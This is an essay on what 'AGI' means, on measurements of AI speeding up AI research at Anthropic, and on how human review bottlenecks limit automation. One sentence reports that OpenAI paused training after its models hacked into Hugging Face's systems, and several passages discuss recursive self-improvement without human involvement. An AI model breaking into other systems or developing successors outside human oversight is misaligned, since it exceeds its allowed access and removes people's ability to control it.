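The main reply is that better methods and cheaper training help in every field. Most AI work uses the transformer, so a better way to train one could improve models for medicine, law and robotics at once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Cheaper training also makes it worth automating jobs that were once too rare. If the price of building a service fell by two thirds every year,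 a $10,000 service with two users would cost each of them about $62 after four years, instead of $5,000. But this assumes that computation is the whole cost. If $4,000 of the original price paid for watching the two users work, and that part stayed the same, each would still pay over $2,000.

Researchers disagree about how far better methods can make up for missing data. Reed cites two researchers who credit most of the past gains in efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study for the claim that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. A reader of Reed's essay adds that generalisation can improve suddenly once training passes some threshold, as it has in small networks, and nobody knows where the threshold is for large ones.

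Continual learning is the most important case, because a system that had it could enter an unfamiliar workplace and collect the missing data itself. Reed doubts that automated researchers could perfect it in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. But AI companies have plenty of real problems in their own offices. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI already helps Anthropic's lawyers process more contracts and its accounts staff process more invoices. A learning algorithm that improved at both tasks over several months would probably work in other offices too, though perhaps not in a hospital.

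Reed's argument works best against the idea of a superintelligence that emerges from a sealed data centre. It is weaker as a reason to expect a slow tail, because AI companies already sell to customers in many industries and can learn from the results. Reed expects superintelligence to come eventually by this slower route, and thinks a company might buy or build businesses to get the practice. But some kinds of practice take a fixed amount of time. If a system must learn from the results of three rounds of two-year projects, and each round depends on lessons from the one before, it needs six years. Running a thousand projects at once gives it more lessons from each round without shortening the rounds.

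### When faster research keeps getting faster

The fourfold speed-up in the example is constant, but AI that improves AI research might produce a speed-up that grows. Cunningham and colleagues describe when this would happen. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Higher efficiency leads to more capable models, which help researchers find the next improvement. But that improvement may be harder to find, because researchers have already found the easy ones.

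With the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if

*s* + *r* × *c* > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. *c* measures how much efficiency raises capability, *r* measures how much capability raises the rate of new improvements, and *s* measures the direct effect of past improvements on new ones. If *s* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the total, *s* + *r* × *c*, is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless companies add people or computers. If better models raise *r* to 1, the total is 1.2, and progress keeps getting faster without more people or computers. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone has been well below 1.

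Automating all of AI research would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good thought it would. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number like the reproduction number for infections. It compares how much each advance helps the next with how much harder the next has become. In that model, too, an explosion starts when the help outweighs the added difficulty, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

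Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that reaching the threshold would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The best score rose seven points between December 2025 and June 2026, which compounds to a 1.8-fold gain in productivity at 9 per cent a point, compared with 2.7-fold at 15 per cent. They stress how uncertain the estimate is, and say the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold could be close.

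Their model also includes a version of the example with seven abilities. They separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so AI could keep getting better at designing AI while its ability to run a clinic improved at the old pace. They think a real acceleration of this kind would probably include mathematics and most programming, where answers are easy to check, and that progress might later spread to other work.

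Even the narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but further improvements to it could not bring the total below 50. Progress would then slow again until AI learned to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

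### How much of the research AI already does

Benchmarks show that AI is getting better at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than deciding which experiment to run. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI automates, and propose tracking other measures, such as how research spending is divided between people and machines.

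Anthropic published a measurement of this kind, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

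How much faster research goes depends on how much AI speeds up the other tasks as well as the 26 per cent. If those 26 per cent took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of another 64 per cent and left the last 10 per cent unchanged, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

People are one of the things that slow automated AI research down. Anthropic found that its AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. When Claude began to write far more code, people couldn't review it fast enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

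In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

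METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the most thorough outside investigation so far. METR had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data for 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models. It estimates that capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

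This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, that requires acceleration with computation held fixed, whereas training computation was still growing, though no faster than before. The two sources also aren't fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

METR also gave reasons why its figure could be too high, such as an unusually slow pace before October 2025. If the normal pace were 20 per cent faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Another possible cause of the acceleration is a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's baseline already includes the first of these models,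 so they are unlikely to explain all of the later rise.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

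The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said, in informal polls and interviews, that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average. Progress has accelerated far less, partly because the staff were describing October, while METR's figure covers a whole year. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. And some of the work consists of waiting for experiments, so a researcher with 12 times as many ideas can't test them all without more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

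METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. He notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR looked, or where. The Indian Express reports a later target for OpenAI, which aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

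Companies may also choose to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

METR's index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which is the most important limit of its result when applied to the last human advantages. The result is stronger evidence about the seven abilities in the example than about the other three. If progress on all ten became 1.9 times as fast, the average wait would be 7.7 years, but if only the seven benefited, it would be 10.6. The true effect is probably in between, because better training methods should help somewhat with nearly everything. If AI research continues to accelerate, the gap between the two cases will widen. At a fourfold speed-up, the average wait would be 3.7 years if all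 ten benefited and 9.4 if only the seven did.

To find out which case we are in, researchers would have to measure whether AI progress is also speeding up on work such as running a long project with changing goals. Such measurements, like tests of continual learning, may take longer than a model stays in use.

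## What the word AGI would refer to

If research speeds up on most abilities but not on the last few, AI will pass people at most kinds of office work long before it passes them at everything. People who use "AGI" for different points in that progress will announce it years apart, even if they agree about what each system can do. In the model of waiting times, AI matches people at 50 of the 100 abilities after 3.4 years, at 90 after 11.3 years and at all 100 after 25.9 years. Someone who defines AGI as being as good as people at most things would announce it about 22 years before someone who defines it as being as good as people at everything.

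### Thresholds and reference groups

The meaning of "AGI" has already changed. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in a paper on military technology, for systems that could work in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* reports that Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Most definitions later dropped physical work. Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American that this happened once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which is much less than Gubrud's definition required.

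*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI and proposes a scale to replace a single threshold. On this scale, an Emerging AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A Competent AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most such tasks, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th. Superintelligence, the highest level, outperforms everyone. The table compares two points on this scale with other definitions. Legg and Goertzel's definition is close to the everyday idea of a machine that can do any task people routinely perform.

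| Definition | What AI must do | Compared with | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None given |
| Legg and Goertzel | Do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | "People" | None given |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Get full marks on ten abilities | A well-educated adult | A list of tasks that graders mark by hand |
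| Morris and colleagues, Competent | Reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the relevant skill | None yet, but they want one that keeps adding tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, Virtuoso | Reach the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the relevant skill | The same |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Match people on ten mental faculties, with no official pass mark | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school | Private tests that an outside body checks |

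Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at Virtuoso, two levels above Legg's, although it looks like one of the easiest to meet because it requires only "most" work. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. A system that writes better contracts than the average lawyer but worse ones than the best would pass only if the standard is average performance. If AI moves slowly through the range of human ability, as it did in chess, it could meet the average standard decades before it meets the higher one.

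The choice of reference group can matter more than the pass mark. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 adults in a country can read Welsh, and a system translates Welsh better than 5 of those 20. Among people with the skill, it is at the 25th percentile, well short of Competent. Among all 1,000 adults, it beats 985 and is above the 98th percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later framework from Google DeepMind, uses a sample of adults in general. The effect should be weaker there because the framework scores broad faculties, such as memory and reasoning, that everybody has to some degree.

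A requirement to reach the human median on all ten faculties is also harder to meet than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be at or above the median on every one. People's scores tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair (and normally distributed scores), only one person in 11 would pass. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write that full marks on their own test represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on it, and that having a college degree isn't enough. Most people would therefore fail these tests, which makes "human-level" a misleading name for the standard they set. The standard may still be reasonable, since an employer can hire different people for different jobs and would want a machine that could replace any of them.

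Morris and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring an AGI to do most tasks instead of all. They don't specify the share, but say it should be very high and probably below 100 per cent, since people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. In the model of waiting times, reaching 100 per cent takes 14.6 years longer than reaching 90 per cent.

Their scale treats breadth as a choice between "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this is the main complaint of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* divides breadth into five levels. An agent at their fourth level can work successfully across most human cognitive domains. The complaint is especially relevant to the modular route, because breadth changes from year to year as developers add one capability after another. A two-way label would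 stay at "narrow" throughout that progress and then switch to "general".

### Impact, internals and behaviour

In a 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They argue that each kind of definition has a fatal flaw.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition picks out something that would matter a great deal, but that it describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, which they shouldn't, so testing a model in a laboratory can't settle the question.

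Morris and colleagues address this by asking whether a system could do the work, regardless of whether anybody deploys it. A model could then qualify even if the law kept it out of hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't find out what a system could do in a real workplace without putting it there, because simulations leave out too many of the complications. I think they are right about running a clinic but too pessimistic about translation or bookkeeping, where a customer can check samples of the work before relying on it.

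The value of "economically valuable" work also changes over time. Suppose people pay $100 billion a year for cognitive work, and AI learns to do $60 billion of it better than people can. By value, AI now outperforms people at most of the work. Competition then cuts the price of the automated work by 90 per cent, while people buy the same amount as before. That work is now worth $6 billion and the rest is still worth $40 billion, so AI outperforms people at only 13 per cent of the work by value. AI would have met the definition of AGI and then stopped meeting it, without any system getting worse. Fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a particular date solves this, as Hanson tried to do when he asked experts to judge their fields by the standards of 20 years earlier, but the charter gives no date.

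Definitions by internals count a system as AGI only if it understands, reasons and learns as people do. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour, but engineers keep building systems that pass the behavioural test without having the internals. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because they care about effects, and they expect large effects long before any system is humanlike in every respect. Krakauer and colleagues would keep them, because they think the internals distinguish intelligence from a large stock of answers.

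Most definitions are of the third kind and rely on behaviour, usually measured by benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers then optimise for the benchmark, and the resulting system may not be useful for anything else. Private tests make such optimisation harder but don't prevent it, because a developer can still train on puzzles of the same type, as Anthropic may have done before Claude Opus 5 was tested on ARC-AGI-3.

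Designers of behavioural tests also have to decide whether tools and modules count, and their choice could change the result for any system assembled from parts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an agent with internet access can download a chess engine and play better than any human. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would assess the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate them from the model and partly because the brain has modules too. It admits that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web searching if the system can look up the answers, so the human participants should at least get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such workarounds, so a system built from specialised modules could pass Google DeepMind's test years before it passed theirs.

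*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under those based on Google DeepMind's levels, a psychological profile, or efficiency at learning new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute and some may be out of date. But the paper makes a good point that the verdicts differ because a percentile, a profile and a learning rate are different quantities, so better measurement won't necessarily make them agree.

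### Who has declared it

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already discuss many subjects and attempt many kinds of tasks in many languages. Morris and colleagues agreed about the range but objected that a model that often gets mathematics wrong isn't good enough at it yet, even if it can attempt it. Both sides had seen the same models, so they disagreed about the definition of AGI.

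It happened again in 2025 with o3, which OpenAI had trained to search the web and use other tools while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called o3 a "jagged AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor, who report both remarks, thought the claim wasn't crazy but was more informative about the term than about o3. They think people disagree because they picture different kinds of work. The model seems to do nearly everything if you mostly need research summaries, but not if you want a trip booked without supervision, because it can't be trusted with a credit card.

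OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark had no room left to measure improvement. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, confirmed that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, but did not accept the nearly perfect score as proof of AGI. It said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reported.

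This is consistent, because, as Morris and colleagues point out, testers can show that a system isn't AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. To count as AGI, a system would have to pass the great majority of a broad set of cognitive tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 consists entirely of unfamiliar games. As long as leading models could hardly play these games, their failure was good evidence against AGI. Astra's result removed that evidence but left open whether the model could, for example, learn a job over several months.

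Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, covered the announcement as news, but TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that it was his second such declaration of the year. The first had cited the popularity of AI agents. The new post gave no definition of AGI, but mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that had trained Astra and the 400,000 that would come online next.

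Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the world was moving into the "AGI era". ASCII's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) quotes his qualification, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". In 2024 Sam Altman had similarly said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree about the month or even the year it arrived. Talking this way is reasonable if abilities arrive gradually, but it makes Brockman's claim almost impossible to refute, because a critic who finds something that Astra can't do has ruled out only one of the three models.

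The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported pushback from AI researchers, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, who disputed the label. Success at turn-based games was unlikely to persuade him, because his definition of AGI requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. One of the five tests he has proposed is working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

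### The contract that depended on AGI

The definition of AGI mattered more to Microsoft and OpenAI than to most people. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI" technologies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that would have cancelled Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which is far too loose to decide who holds those rights.

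According to press reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more precise definition in 2023. AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this definition has little to do with general intelligence, since the iPhone has also earned billions.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft in October. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products, the most valuable part of the deal, would now last until 2032 whether or not AGI came first. Several other parts of the deal still depended on AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research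 methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to want AGI declared early, and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. Suppose the shared revenue was $5 billion a year, and AGI arrived in 2027 under one reasonable definition and in 2029 under another. The choice of definition would then be worth $10 billion. The panel would have had to choose without an agreed test.

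On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced these terms. Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both announced these terms without mentioning AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause had gone, and Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred the same from the phrase about technology progress. They are very probably right about the payments and the exclusive rights. Neither company said what happened to the rights to research methods, so the contract may still mention AGI. The publicly known replacements for it are calendar dates and a sum of money, and both companies will be able to tell when they have reached them.

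### Thresholds for one danger at a time

Safety rules have a similar problem, and the companies mostly deal with it in their safety frameworks by setting thresholds in single domains, such as cyber attack or biological weapons. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, and Morris and colleagues describe it as a set of levels modelled on those that biology laboratories use. Each level identifies dangerous capabilities and specifies how the company must contain or restrict a model that has them.

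This suits jagged systems better than a threshold at AGI would. A model might be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus while it still forgets what its user said last week. It could get zero for long-term memory on the ten-ability score, so a rule that took effect at AGI would not apply to it. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and say that such systems can arrive before or after it. Their list also includes AI that can carry out all of AI research without people. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still want early warning systems for it, and they note that no definition of AGI would provide one.

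Morris and colleagues linked risks to their general levels, expecting mass job losses to become a concern at Expert and many of the extreme risks at Virtuoso or above. But a single level for the whole system can't show the order in which it acquired its skills. They warned that this order could matter, because strong knowledge of chemical engineering, for example, might be dangerous if it came before sound ethical reasoning.

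Single-domain thresholds have vague borders too, because someone has to decide how much help with a virus is too much. They can also miss a danger that comes from a combination of ordinary skills, such as persuading people, managing money and writing software, none of which would cross a threshold alone. A broad measure of ability is still useful for noticing a system with such a combination.

### What the term is still good for

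Some critics call the term empty. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

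A term with a vague border can still be meaningful. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but a four-year-old is clearly a child and a forty-year-old an adult. Countries that need a precise border choose one, such as the eighteenth birthday. Similarly, a chess program clearly isn't AGI, and a system that could learn and do any desk job as well as the people who now do it clearly would be. Gopnik's point about conflicting abilities doesn't change this, because such a system could have separate modules for fast learning and careful planning.

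The comparison with adulthood is limited because age is a single quantity, while the rival definitions of AGI measure several. People need to agree on what to measure before a cut-off can help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that they may never fully agree, since calling something intelligent is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having. It recommends the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing a loose everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a particular purpose. For example, people who disagree about whether a room is warm can still agree that it is 19 degrees. For AGI, a labour ministry might use a measure based on jobs and a psychologist one based on mental faculties, as long as each says which measure they are using.

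*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is the most developed attempt at a fixed measure. It still describes a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people as a historic milestone, and it proposes using evidence rather than declarations to establish when that milestone has been reached. People and machines would take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show which percentile the system reaches on each faculty. Such a profile would have made the quarrel over Astra more useful, because Huang and Marcus would have had to say which faculties they meant.

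Nobody can produce the full profile yet. The authors find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and they are working with academics to fill them. At least two of these gaps, learning and social cognition, are close to the areas where people seem likely to keep an advantage longest. The tests are therefore better at measuring abilities where AI has already caught up than those that would decide whether it had reached AGI.

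Someone also has to choose the tests and revise them. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark that keeps adding tasks, which makes it harder to train for but means that systems passing in 2027 and 2030 might not have passed the same test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends that any public body adopting a definition ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, and who can change it later. Google DeepMind sells AI systems, so these questions apply to its framework too, although the framework calls for an independent third party to check both the tests and the results.

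## What would change when the last human advantage falls

AGI could be important even if people disagree about its definition. Historians argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they agree that it changed how people lived. To judge whether AGI would matter in the same way, we can compare a hypothetical system that beats people at 99 of 100 cognitive tasks with one that beats them at all 100. AGI is a milestone if people can do much more with the second system.

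### Why it might change very little

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, and they contrast it with the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, so it was clear when the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. The bomb also had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War quickly and changing the balance of power for decades. They expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor immediate effects. They think that no level of ability has any special significance, and that a company's declaration of AGI will give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. *At a glance*, their guide to their own essays, still listed this argument as foundational in September 2026, summarising it as "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

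In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, mainly because adoption is slow. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise, while governments wrote new rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, an economy doubles in about 23 years and more than quadruples in 50, so the total change is enormous although no single year stands out. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

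*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, objects that gradual effects don't prove that AI is continuous with past technologies. AI differs from them in at least one way that affects the speed of adoption. Engineers had to work out how to rearrange factories around electric motors. But much of the work of adopting AI is cognitive, and a system that could learn any desk job could also redesign a department, write the training course and draft the application to the regulator. The last human advantages may therefore be part of what makes adoption slow, especially if one of them is learning a new job. Adoption could then speed up when those advantages disappear, although customers would still take time to trust the system and legislators to pass laws.

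A jagged system can also have large effects early, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Suppose a job takes 100 hours at $50 an hour, and AI learns to do one more hour of the work at a time, for almost nothing. By the time AI does 90 of the hours, the customer saves $4,500. The last hour saves another $50. Someone who needs the job done only once a year, such as a tax return, gets nearly all of the benefit long before AI can do all of it.

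### Why the last tasks might matter most

People want as much as they can get of some kinds of work, such as medical research. For this work, what matters is how much a fixed number of people can produce, and the last few tasks can hold back everything else. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people do, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

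times as fast. This is the general form of Amdahl's law, which also limits how much automation can speed up AI research. If AI does 95 hours of a 100-hour job 100 times as fast, those hours shrink to 0.95. People still need 5 hours for the rest, so the job takes 5.95 hours and goes 16.8 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
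|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and automating the last hundredth also doubles it, from 50 to 100. Every hour of work that AI takes over saves the same amount of time, but near the end the work takes so little time that one hour is half of it.

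The size of the last step depends on how far ahead AI is at everything else. If AI works 10 times as fast as people, adding the last module raises the overall speed from 9.2 to 10 times human speed, which few people would notice. If AI works 1,000 times as fast, the overall speed rises elevenfold, from 91 to 1,000. This weakens the argument that AGI won't matter because AI will already be far beyond people in most fields. The further ahead AI gets in those fields, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting for people, and the more it speeds up when it no longer has to wait.

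In the bottom row, AI is assumed to do the last task as fast as the others, but a system only has to match people at that task to count as AGI. If it took an hour over the last task, as a person does, it would still complete each job only 50 times as fast. But its owner could run a thousand copies tomorrow, which is much easier than finding a thousand more specialists.

The formula also applies only if every task is necessary, and often some are not. If AI can handle everything in a house sale except writing the thank-you card, the estate agent can skip the card. A robot that can't tie a bow can still wrap presents if the shop uses stickers instead. Where people can skip or replace the last tasks, it hardly matters whether AI ever learns them.

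### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions that people can use).

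If the bottleneck formula described this work exactly, writing code would be about a quarter of the effort behind a release. Writing it instantly would raise the number of releases by at most 32 per cent, so the developers would already have had nearly all of the possible gain. The estimate is rough, partly because AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same task.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by *A*, while the effort people put into the next stage, such as review, stays the same. The output of that stage is multiplied by

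(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

and θ is the percentage by which output rises at first for each extra 1 per cent of code. If θ is 0.5 and there is 100 times as much code, output rises about 30-fold when σ is 2, tenfold as σ approaches 1, and only 1.26-fold when σ is 0.25. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25. At that value a million times as much code would still raise output only 1.26-fold, because people couldn't check it.

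This calculation may overstate how tight the bottleneck is in the long run, because it keeps people's effort at each later stage fixed. But a programmer who no longer writes code can spend the day reviewing it. The bottleneck formula allows for this, so it gives a speed-up of almost 2 when AI does half the work 100 times as fast.

A company can also review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. After ten months, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, with the rest of the increase due to other changes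 over the same period.

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each one roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

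In this company, human review was partly a bottleneck and partly a task managers could replace or do without. Automated reviewers took over much of the work without anyone having to show that they were as good as people. If other employers behave the same way, people could lose the last tasks in many jobs before AI matches them at those tasks. AGI would then arrive after much of the change people expect it to cause.

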